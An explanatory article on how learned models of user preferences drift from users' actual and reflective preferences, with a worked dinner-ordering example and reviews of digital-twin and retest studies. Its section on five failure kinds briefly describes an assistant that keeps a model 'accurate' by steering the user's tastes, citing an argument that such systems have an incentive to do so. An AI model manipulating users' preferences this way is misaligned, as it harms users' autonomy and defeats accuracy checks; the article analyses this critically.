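# How accurate learned models of user preferences stay over time, and what a mismatch costs the user

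## What a learned model of preferences records

A preference model is any learned function or record that predicts which option a particular user prefers. Recommender systems use one to pick the next video or product for someone. AI assistants that keep notes on their users also depend on one, as do "digital twins". *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines digital twins as simulations that use one person's real responses to try to answer new questions as that person would.

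All of these systems act on evidence that ends at some date. A snapshot is a preference model that the system keeps using unchanged after its latest evidence. The user's preferences can change after that date, for example when they change jobs, fall ill or get bored. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out that existing techniques for making AI systems follow human preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed. They also note that the systems can change those preferences. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes methods that fit a language model to a single user on similar grounds.

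A snapshot can differ from the user's actual preference, which is what they prefer at the moment the model acts. It can also differ from their reflective preference, which is what they would prefer, or endorse preferring, after adequate information and thought. Philosophers and economists give competing versions of this second definition.

### The evidence

People who build recommenders divide their evidence into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is what a user gives on purpose to express a preference, such as a star rating, a thumbs down or a tap on "Not interested". Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as clicks, purchases and time spent on a page. Explicit feedback is clearer but scarce, because few users give it. Those who do tend to be more expressive. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. *Intelligent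 Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the standard reasons: a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a present for someone else, and a user who never touched an item may never have seen it.

Users also change their behavior because they know the system is recording it. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found that people deliberately skipped or clicked posts to influence what they were shown next. The paper opens with a design student who skips videos she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive. A system that counts each skip as a dislike will wrongly infer that she dislikes those videos. The interviews show that people do this, but not how often.

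Even sincere behaviour can give a false picture of what someone wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has absent-mindedly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping the host will take it away. The host's inference relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. The paper argues that the user models behind online platforms generally rely on the same assumption.

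The preference data used to train language models usually consist of pairwise choices, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the method's appeal to the fact that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce that mark to a win or loss before training, which discards the strength of the preference. A win also means only that the answer beat the alternative shown, and both may have been poor. Data on a single user are even more limited. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) notes that each user supplies only a few pairs, and that each pair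 is uncertain evidence of what that user prefers.

Users state their wishes at particular times, and those wishes can contradict each other, even though they seem to be the most direct evidence of preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and who later tells it to ignore that and order her a burger or something similar. Conversation gives less direct evidence. In an example from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never the new preference, so an assistant can search the whole transcript and find only the old preference.

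### Three forms of model

A *scoring function* takes an option, usually with some context, and returns a number. For language models, engineers typically build one by adding a small output layer to an existing model, so that it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The function can rank options the user has never seen. Users have trouble correcting it because nobody can easily work out a person's tastes from its parameters.

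A *written profile or memory* is text about the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have adopted memory that persists between sessions. Typically, the system puts a list of memories in the assistant's prompt, along with directions for using them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one prompt that instructs the assistant to use memories where they are relevant and not to force them in, and another that instructs it always to look for a connection between the query and its information about the user. A stored sentence about liking stew could affect far more answers under the second prompt.

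Profiles also lose information when systems summarize or retrieve it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) notes that long histories must be condensed into lossy summaries because a prompt can hold only a limited amount of text. Systems that fetch only the relevant memories depend on the quality of the search. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that keyword search may match the words in a request but miss the need behind them. For example, a request for "dinner" might not find a remark about cholesterol.

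The third form is a *language model prompted to answer as the person*. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, producing transcripts of roughly 6,500 words, and also surveyed them. They then put a participant's material into a model's prompt, told the model to imitate that participant, and asked it questions whose answers they had held back. Other projects use only surveys. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses a dataset of more than two thousand people's answers to 500 input questions and 88 held-back ones.

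These forms can be combined. SynthesizeMe, for example, writes a persona from a user's pairwise choices and feeds it to a model that scores answers. The forms can also be compared, because each can yield a probability that the user will choose one option over another. Park and colleagues had their simulations of 200 of the participants give a probability for every answer option. An analysis of how a model goes wrong can therefore use the scoring function, the simplest of the three, to represent the others.

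### Utility, reward and the Bradley-Terry formula

A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers. The usual justification is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of such a function. The counterpart in machine learning is a reward function, which gives a number for an action in a given situation. Training pushes the system towards actions that bring high total reward. A reward model is a reward function that engineers estimate from people's judgments. For an assistant whose only job is to order a dish that its user likes, the user's utility for the dish can serve directly as the reward.

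A single score per option cannot always represent real preferences. *REBEL* (2024) gives the clearest example, a person or group that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the way an interface displays the options can change what people prefer. It also notes that human preferences drift, whereas reinforcement learning was developed around fixed rewards.

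Most reward models nevertheless start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. If option A has score $r_A$ and option B has score $r_B$, the probability that the person picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The model calculates the probability that a person will choose one option over another as the logistic function of the first option's score minus the second's. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Under this formula, people are somewhat inconsistent and choose the higher-scored option more often, but not every time. Adding 10 to both scores changes no predictions, because only the difference matters.

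### Ana's dinners

Suppose an assistant orders dinner for a user named Ana and can choose either a hearty dish or a light one. Ana and her scores are invented for illustration.

| | Hearty | Light | Difference | Probability of hearty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's actual preference, month 0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.4 | 0.80 |
| Ana's actual preference, month 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Ana's reflective preference, month 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
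| The assistant's model, months 0 to 6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.4 | 0.80 |

The figure of 0.27 is how often Ana would pick the hearty dish if she chose by her reflective scores.

The assistant could have learned its month-0 scores simply by watching. Say it logs 100 dinners around month 0, and Ana picks hearty at 80 of them. Training looks for the scores that make this log most probable, and it does so by penalising surprise. With the difference at 1.4, a hearty dinner is unsurprising and pushes the difference up by only 0.20 of a unit step, while a light dinner is surprising and pulls it down by 0.80. Eighty small pushes and twenty large pulls cancel out, so the estimate settles there. (The exact value is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39.)

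The assistant has no record of why Ana chose as she did. From choices between these two dishes alone, it also can't tell whether a later shift came from her liking hearty food less or light food more. The difference between how much she likes the two dishes falls by 1.8 over six months, 1.4 because she likes the hearty dish less and 0.4 because she likes the light one more, but the assistant can infer only the total from her choices.

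One light dinner in the second week does not mean that her taste has changed, because she already picks the light dish one night in five at month 0. Noise is variation in a user's choices that reflects no change in what they prefer. A preference change is a lasting difference between what a user prefers at two times, such as her move from 0.80 to 0.40.

### Five kinds of failure

The assistant's model may be *wrong when learned*. Suppose Ana's parents were visiting during the first 100 dinners and she often ordered light food for their sake, so that hearty won only 40 times. The assistant would learn a difference of −0.4 and predict hearty with probability 0.40, when Ana herself would choose it with probability 0.80. A small sample can cause a similar error. At month 0, Ana would pick hearty six times or fewer in about one of every eight logs of ten dinners, and six out of ten implies a probability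 of 0.60. The model learned during the parents' visit happens to be exactly right at month 6, so a test at one date cannot show whether a model learned well.

In the main version of the story, the model was right at month 0 but is *outdated* by month 6. The assistant still predicts hearty with probability 0.80 and ranks it first, but Ana now prefers the light dish three nights in five. Her old liking for hearty food is now an outdated preference, one that she once held and the model still attributes to her. HorizonBench describes this situation formally. The value of a response depends on the user's current state, but the model has only the history. If its score still depends on the earlier state, it ranks options by a reward the user no longer holds. Ana's later orders contain the information the assistant needs to correct the model.

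No such correction exists when a model is *wrong about the future*. Suppose that at month 0 the assistant buys a prepaid plan that delivers hearty dinners at month 6. Its model describes Ana perfectly on the day of purchase, and the later mismatch is the same as before, 0.80 against 0.40. Faster updating would not have helped, because the evidence of her change did not exist yet. The assistant needed a forecast, and asking Ana might not have supplied one, because people tend to predict that their future tastes will be closer to their present ones than they turn out to be (projection bias).

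A model can also be *accurate only because it changed the user*. Suppose Ana's taste starts to drift towards light food, but a hearty dinner arrives every evening and pulls it back. At month 6 her scores are again 2.0 and 0.6, the model predicts 0.80, and she picks hearty with probability 0.80. The model passes every test of accuracy. Detecting the fault would require comparing her scores with the 0.6 and 1.0 she would have reached if the assistant had left her alone, which nobody can observe. This can happen without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system trained straightforwardly to satisfy users' future preferences has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

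Finally, a model may be *accurate about choices she does not endorse*. If the assistant gets fresh evidence at month 6, it learns scores of 0.6 for hearty and 1.0 for light, and predicts hearty with probability 0.40, which matches her behaviour exactly. By her reflective scores, though, she would choose hearty on 27 evenings in 100, so an assistant that reproduces her habits serves it on 13 evenings too many. The error depends on how the assistant uses the scores. Both sets rank the light dish first, so an assistant that always orders the higher-scored dish would order light every night with either set. With a third dish on the menu, or a discount on the stew, the two sets could easily lead it to order different dinners.

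## Accuracy at the time of learning and its upper limit

To test whether a model was accurate when learned, researchers hold back some of a person's answers and have the model predict them. The share it predicts correctly is its *raw accuracy*. This figure is hard to interpret alone because people don't reliably give the same answer to the same question twice. Researchers therefore ask the same people some of the questions again, often about two weeks later. *Test-retest consistency* is how often a person's two answers agree, and *normalised accuracy* is the model's raw accuracy divided by that consistency. As *Synthetic Personalities* explains, a value of 1.0 means that the model matches a participant's answers as well as the participant does two weeks later.

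### Scoring a model of Ana

At month 0, Ana picks the hearty dish with probability 0.80, so a model that always predicts "hearty" is right 80% of the time. If nothing distinguishes the evenings when she orders light from the others, no model can do better.

If Ana chooses on two evenings and her second choice does not depend on her first, she picks hearty both times with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and light both times with probability 0.2² = 0.04. Her choices therefore agree 68% of the time, and the model's normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

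| Model of Ana at month 0 | Raw accuracy | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts hearty | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Predicts hearty at random, 80% of the time | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The model in the second row copies Ana's habits exactly, but it scores lower than the crude rule above it. Noise in only one of her choices affects the rule's score, while a comparison of two choices is affected by noise in both. With two options and independent choices, normalised accuracy can reach about 1.21, when the person picks her favourite about 71% of the time.

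Normalised accuracy can therefore exceed 1, and a score near 1 does not mean that the model copies the person perfectly. The always-hearty rule does not show how often Ana wants something light. It may not even reflect anything specific to Ana, since a model of the average customer would make the same predictions if most customers like hearty food. The coin's score of 0.74 also shows that guessing can produce a seemingly good result. A normalised score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a model built without data about that person.

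### Rating noise and the "magic barrier"

The same limit applies to recommenders that predict star ratings. Suppose Ana's settled opinion of a stew is worth 4 stars, but the ratings she enters vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, depending on her mood and what she ate the day before. A model that represented her opinion exactly would predict 4 every time, and its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) would still be 0.6. Recommender researchers call this minimum error the magic barrier. If a recommender gets below it on some set of ratings, it did so by chance or by fitting the noise in that set.

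Estimating the barrier requires people to rate the same things again, as they did with films in an early experiment by Amatriain and colleagues in 2009. The difference between the two ratings has to be divided by √2, because both contain noise. For Ana, the root-mean-square difference is 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85, while the barrier is 0.6. Someone who takes 0.85 as the barrier will wrongly conclude that a model with an error of 0.70 has beaten it, when the model's error could still fall by 0.10. The correction assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent. If a user remembers her first rating and repeats it, the estimate of her noise will be too low.

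### The interview study

Park and colleagues planned their study around a retest. Their interviews used a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans about their lives. Researchers outside the team wrote the script, so it was not tailored to the test questions. The AI interviewer asked 99 scripted questions aloud, starting with the participant's life story, and added about 82 follow-up questions per person.

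Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes to politics, religion, family and institutions. They also filled in a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits and played five economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to put into a shared pot. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games, but not the interview.

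The team collected its data in the summer of 2024 and first ran the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, leaving 150. When the model predicted a personality trait, they also hid the participant's answers to every item on that trait.

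| | Same guess for everyone | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and surveys | Participants two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes: exact matches | 59.3% | 60.4% | 69.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality: correlation | – | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Personality: mean error, 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Economic games: mean error, 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

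The guess in the first column is the sample's most common answer for attitudes and its average for the other measures.

In predicting attitudes, the simulations that used both interviews and surveys had a normalised accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for those that used only demographics. Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 0.75, so the demographic simulations gained little from knowledge of individuals. A fairer comparison uses the participants' own retest, which scored 19.1 percentage points above the demographic simulations. The simulations that used interviews and surveys close 12.4 of those points, or roughly two thirds.

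Even the retest figure may not be the true upper limit. On the survey's yes/no questions, participants agreed with themselves 88.4% of the time, and the richest simulation was right 83.8% of the time. Suppose, as for Ana, that the two answers to a question are independent. If participants are certain about most questions and equally likely to give either answer on the rest, no model can beat 88.4%, because a model can match those random answers only half the time, just as the participants do. If they waver slightly on every question, a perfect predictor could reach about 94%. The simulation could therefore be five to ten percentage points below the best possible score.

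The simulations' answers vary little between runs. Park and colleagues ran the richest simulation twice for 200 participants, and it gave the same attitude answers 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the participants themselves. In this respect it is more like the always-hearty rule than a copy of Ana.

The personality result shows another way the ratio can mislead. Park and colleagues report a normalised value of 1.00 for the richest simulation, but dividing its correlation of 0.86 by the retest's 0.95 gives only 0.91. The difference probably comes from the order of averaging. *Synthetic Personalities* describes the study's method as dividing each participant's score by that participant's consistency, and an average of ratios can exceed the ratio of the averages. If a model is right 70% of the time for each of two people, one with a consistency of 90% and the other 50%, their ratios are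 0.78 and 1.40. These average 1.09, but the ratio of the averages is 1.00 because the model and the people both average 70%.

In the economic games, no simulation did meaningfully better than predicting the sample's average choice for everyone, however much information it had about the person. Park and colleagues attribute this to the simulations' tendency to make the choices that earn the most money, which they call hyper-rationality. Participants put about 74% of their stake into the shared pot, while the simulation with the most information about them predicted 56%. Interviews may reveal the values people profess but not what they do when generosity costs them money.

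### Twin-2K-500 and the funhouse mirrors

Park and colleagues have not released the interviews, which makes their result hard for others to check. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public data set built for the same kind of test. The researchers asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three waves in early 2025, on topics including personality, reasoning, money and purchases. Two weeks after the third wave, they began asking the same people 88 of the questions again. They then gave a language model each person's other answers and had it predict the answers to those 88.

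Toubia and colleagues give partial credit for near misses. They divide the size of each miss by the range of the scale and subtract the result from 1, so predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale earns 0.83. The twins scored 71.7% and the participants' own retest scored 81.7%, for a normalised accuracy of about 0.88. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which normalises to 0.72, so the twins' score was a little over halfway between guessing and the retest score. The team also tried about a dozen variations, including other language models, summaries of the person, step-by-step reasoning and some fine-tuning, and all of them scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

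This first test had no demographics-only baseline. Several of the same researchers added one in a much larger test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and put the same questions to the participants' digital twins.

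| Information given to the model | Accuracy, with partial credit | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that chance could easily produce. But they improved the correlation, which measures whether the twins' answers tend to be higher for people whose own answers are higher. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model predicts 3 for both and misses each by one point. A richer model predicts 3 and 5, which also misses each by one point but puts the two people in the right order. Such a model could help a company decide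 whom to approach first, but it would be much less useful to an assistant that has to get one user's answer right.

The correlation of 0.197 and the 0.86 that Park and colleagues report for personality measure different things. The 0.86 comes from comparing the five traits within each person. A model that gave everyone the typical profile would already get much of this pattern right, because average scores differ between traits. In the Twin-2K-500 sample, the average was 4.0 out of 5 for agreeableness and 2.7 for neuroticism. For the simulations based on interviews alone, Park and colleagues also report the harder comparison, across people. The personality correlation falls from 0.83 within people to 0.56 across people, compared with 0.86 for the participants' retest. For the games, it falls from 0.48 to 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the retest.

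Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people themselves.
- *Stereotyping.* The answers were closer still to those of the demographics-only model. The average distance was 0.13 of the scale, compared with 0.25 for the real person.
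- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- *Ideological biases.* Twins expressed more trust in other people than their human counterparts did, and were also more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins knew too much and reasoned too well. Toubia and colleagues had already seen a clear case, in which a vaccine with a 5% risk of death protects against a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their twins did.

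Better language models may not fully solve this problem. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any variant was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on everyone's background data and up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. Its correlation stayed below 0.29. The many earlier answers seem to contain only modest information about these outcomes.

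Park and colleagues repeated several of these checks and got a better picture. Their demographics-only simulations agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time, just as the critique would predict. Interviews and surveys together reversed the order, to 64% and 73%. The same material roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured, with hyper-rationality the exception. (Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations. The study's design and data collection came first.)

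The studies differ in their language models and in the information they used about each person, but the choice of test questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Predicting someone's view on one social issue from their views on many others is easier than predicting their reaction to an unfamiliar experiment. Park and colleagues found that, even after they removed overlapping questions, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave grounds for inferring it in about four in ten. *Synthetic Personalities* fits this pattern. Its twins of 500 members of a German household panel predicted answers to held-back questions from the same panel with 78.8% accuracy, counting partial credit, and a correlation across people of 0.59. An assistant's accuracy in predicting a user's dinner choices is therefore weak evidence that it can accurately predict their choices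 about holidays or medical care.

### What a two-week retest cannot show

All of these scores describe models soon after they were learned. Park and colleagues chose a two-week retest partly because few attitudes should change in that time. They compared it with long-term panels of the General Social Survey, which question the same people every two years. On 108 of 131 shared questions, two-week consistency was higher than the reliability estimated from the panels. That comparison measures how consistently people answer, not how well a simulation built in 2024 would predict their answers in 2026. Peng and colleagues tested their twins two to five months after the evidence for them was collected, but they asked new questions, so their results cannot separate the effect of the evidence's age from the difficulty of the questions.

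A longer test would also need a carefully chosen denominator. By month 6, Ana picks hearty with probability 0.40, so the rule that always predicts hearty is right 40% of the time. Dividing that accuracy by her consistency at month 0, which was 0.68, gives a normalised accuracy of 0.59. Dividing it by the probability that two choices made around month 6 agree, which is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, gives 0.77. Dividing it by the probability that a choice from month 0 agrees with one from month 6, which is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, gives 0.91.

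The last figure is almost as high as the best attitude score in the interview study, even though the model now predicts the wrong dish three nights in five. Ana's change of taste lowered both the model's accuracy and her agreement with her earlier self, so dividing the first by the second hides most of the drop in accuracy. To measure how well a snapshot has lasted, researchers would need to question people twice within a short time at the later date, so that the denominator reflects the noise in their answers but not the change in their preferences.

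## Preference change and how it is told apart from noise

If Ana orders the light dish once in month 3, the assistant cannot tell from that dinner whether she has tired of hearty food, had a passing craving or found the stew too expensive that week. Researchers have the same problem when they ask someone a question twice and get different answers.

### Why an answer changes

Some answers differ by chance. Ana might tap the wrong dish, or like both about equally and pick one. She might also be in a mood where she really wants something light, but be back to her usual tastes a week later. That mood counts as noise too, because a preference change has to last, but an assistant that noticed it should still order the light dish that evening.

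Changed circumstances are harder to classify. Suppose Ana has taken up running in the evenings, and heavy food now makes her feel ill. She still wants a good meal and a comfortable evening, but she now needs a different dish to get them. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat apparent changes of taste as changes in circumstances like Ana's. They hypothesised that tastes are stable over time and similar between people, so economists should look for differences in prices and incomes whenever behaviour changes. They defined prices and incomes broadly enough to include a person's time and skills.

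One of Stigler and Becker's examples is that people who hear a lot of good music often come to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall had attributed this to a change in taste. Stigler and Becker instead write the listener's utility as $U(M, Z)$, where $M$ is the amount of music appreciation and $Z$ is everything else. Listeners produce appreciation from the time they spend listening and the skill they have built up from earlier listening ("consumption capital"). As their skill grows, an hour of listening produces more appreciation, so each unit takes less time. Listeners then consume more appreciation, while $U$ stays the same.

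Ana's scores fit this form. Let $x$ be 1 if she runs in the evenings and 0 if she does not, and let her score for hearty minus her score for light be $1.4 - 1.8x$. The same formula gives +1.4 at month 0, when she does not run, and −0.4 at month 6, when she does. An assistant that knew about the running could use this formula for years, while one that knew only the dishes would become outdated. If Ana injures her ankle and stops running, the stable formula predicts that she will go back to hearty food at once, whereas a change in her taste itself predicts that she will go on preferring light food.

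The objection to stable tastes is that someone can always propose another $x$, even one that nobody can observe. Stigler and Becker concede that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. When $x$ is unobservable, both accounts support the same predictions. A preference model has to predict which option the user prefers, so Ana's move from hearty to light is a preference change on either account. The cause matters mainly because it affects how long the new preference will last.

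### Asking the same question again

Researchers can separate noise, moods and lasting change by asking a person the same question again within one sitting, a few days later and months later. Noise alone produces the same amount of disagreement between the person's answers at every interval. Moods add disagreement once the two answers fall on different days, but waiting longer adds no more. If preferences are gradually changing, disagreement keeps growing with the interval.

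Suppose Ana's 0.80 probability of picking hearty at month 0 is an average over two moods. The probability is 0.95 on half of her evenings and 0.65 on the other half. If the assistant asks her twice in one evening, her answers differ 9.5% of the time in the first mood (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) and 45.5% of the time in the second (2 × 0.65 × 0.35), or 27.5% on average. If it asks her on two different evenings, her answers differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.80 × 0.20).

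| How often Ana's two answers differ | Same evening | A week apart | Six months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Noise and moods | 27.5% | 32% | 32% |
| Noise, moods and a changed taste | 27.5% | 32% | 56% |

The first two figures in the last row are for month 0. Not all of the later rise to 56% comes from Ana's change of taste. At month 6 she is closer to indifferent between the dishes, so two answers given on different evenings around that date would differ 48% of the time. The fair comparison is with the average of 32% and 48%, which is 40%. That leaves 16 percentage points of extra disagreement, exactly the square of the shift in her probability from 0.80 to 0.40. The same holds for any two probabilities $p$ and $q$, provided that the answers are independent:

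$$\underbrace{p(1-q) + q(1-p)}_{\text{disagreement between dates}} - \underbrace{\left[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\right]}_{\text{average disagreement within dates}} = (p-q)^2$$

Small changes are therefore very hard to detect this way. A shift from 0.80 to 0.70 adds only one percentage point of disagreement, too little to detect in a few hundred repeated answers.

Memory can distort this comparison, as it can repeated film ratings. If Ana repeats an answer she remembers from earlier the same evening, her answers that evening will agree too closely, and ordinary noise between days will look like changes in mood. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated the same research idea twice, among other ideas, a median of 23 days apart, without knowing it would reappear. The investigators recorded the gap between ratings and the time of day to check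 for artefacts. Two ratings per person are enough to detect a shift that most people share, because noise tends to cancel in the average, but changes in opposite directions cancel too. With only two ratings, the investigators cannot tell whether a particular researcher changed their mind or answered erratically.

### The kidney-allocation study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants some questions more than once, both within and between sessions. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these comparisons. Six appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled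 to make the repeats harder to recognise.

The six repeated comparisons varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven facts favoured one patient and one fact favoured the other. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three valid sessions. Just 132 completed all five.

The study's measure of *response stability* is the share of times a person chose their own most common answer:

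$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the person chose their usual patient}}{\text{times they saw the comparison}}$$

Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose the same patient eight times scores 0.80. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

These percentages are lower than the rate at which two answers disagree. At month 0, Ana chooses against her usual option 20% of the time, but two of her choices differ 32% of the time. The measure also gives scores that are too high for people who saw a comparison only a few times. Someone who chose by coin toss at all six showings in three sessions would score about 0.66 on average, because one option usually comes up more often by chance.

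A more serious limitation is that response stability combines repeats within a session with repeats across sessions, so the 6–20% figure mixes noise, moods and any lasting change. Other researchers could compare the two kinds of repeat separately, because the design allows it and Keswani and colleagues have released their data.

Participants were less consistent when the comparison was difficult for them, when they weighed more facts and when they took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. The link with difficulty does not support this conclusion, because they call a comparison difficult when the person's estimated scores for the two patients are close. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, close scores make choices less consistent even if the person's preferences don't change. When the gap between Ana's scores for the two dishes shrinks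 from 1.4 to 0.4, the chance that she makes the same choice twice falls from 68% to 52%.

Their *model stability* measure is better suited to detecting change. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the 60 answers. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions matched, with a correction for chance:

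$$\text{model stability} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would produce 50%, the stability is 0.70. Models fitted to only 60 answers will differ somewhat even if the person's preferences never change, but this difference should be as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions eight days apart. A decline in stability as the gap grows therefore suggests something more than noise. The study found such a decline, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between model stability and the time between sessions.

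This relationship is weak, with elapsed time accounting for only about 1.4% of the variation in the ranks. Each person also supplied several overlapping pairs of sessions, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Participants also gained practice as time passed. Between the first session and the fifth, each answered well over a hundred further comparisons, which could have changed how they answered even if a week without that practice would not have.

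The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure.

| | Session models more stable | Session models less stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers more stable** | 147 people, who relied more and more on the fact they found most important | 49 people, who did the same but began by weighing more facts |
| **Answers less stable** | 55 people, who kept weighing many facts in much the same way | 153 people, who weighed the most facts and kept changing the weights |

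About three quarters of participants were in the two groups that scored high on both measures or low on both. Noise alone would tend to produce this pattern, because erratic answers produce erratic session models. The evidence that the last group kept changing its weights is also weaker than it looks. It is a correlation of 0.74 between session number and a running total of past shifts, and some of that correlation is automatic because a running total can only rise.

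Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the people who came to rely on fewer facts. They may have been tired, in which case an AI system should follow their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case the later answers are the better guide. Because the choices fit both explanations, the researchers suggest asking people for their reasons.

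The five sessions took about eight days on average, so the study cannot show whether a new way of choosing would last for months. Because the patients were hypothetical, it also cannot show how people's views would change after they had lived with the result of a decision. The participants were laypeople, and many may never have thought about who should get a kidney, so some of what looks like preference change may be people forming a preference for the first time.

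### Ratings before and after life events

The human data that Li and colleagues released with HorizonBench, in its version of November 2026, cover 13 weeks and more familiar subjects. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, including preferences about food, daily routine, risk and ways of working. At each survey they also described a new experience that they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later they reported whether it had happened and rated those six again. (They also forecast their own later ratings, which bear on a separate question, whether people can predict their future preferences.)

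Of the planned events, 470 took place or were under way by the next survey and had complete ratings. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. 17.5% of events met this criterion, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.2% to 21.9%. Based on this estimate, they set the rate at which life events change the preferences of HorizonBench's simulated users at 15%.

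The estimate depends heavily on how far a rating must move before it counts.

| Minimum move, in points | Events counted as changing preferences | Average number of ratings that moved | Average size of those moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.6% | 3.92 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 45.7% | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 17.5% | 2.61 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 2.58 | 4.45 |

The last two columns describe only the events that met the definition. Li and colleagues chose three points to capture large changes, and two to five preferences because each change in their simulation alters that many. The rule suits their purpose but is awkward as a general definition of change, because it excludes events that greatly changed only one of the six preferences and events that changed all six.

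The main weakness of the estimate is that it has no comparison rate for two weeks without such an event, when some ratings would have moved anyway. Suppose nobody's preferences changed and each of the six ratings independently had a 13% chance of moving three or more points through noise. Two to five of them would then move that far about 18% of the time, which would account for the whole estimate.

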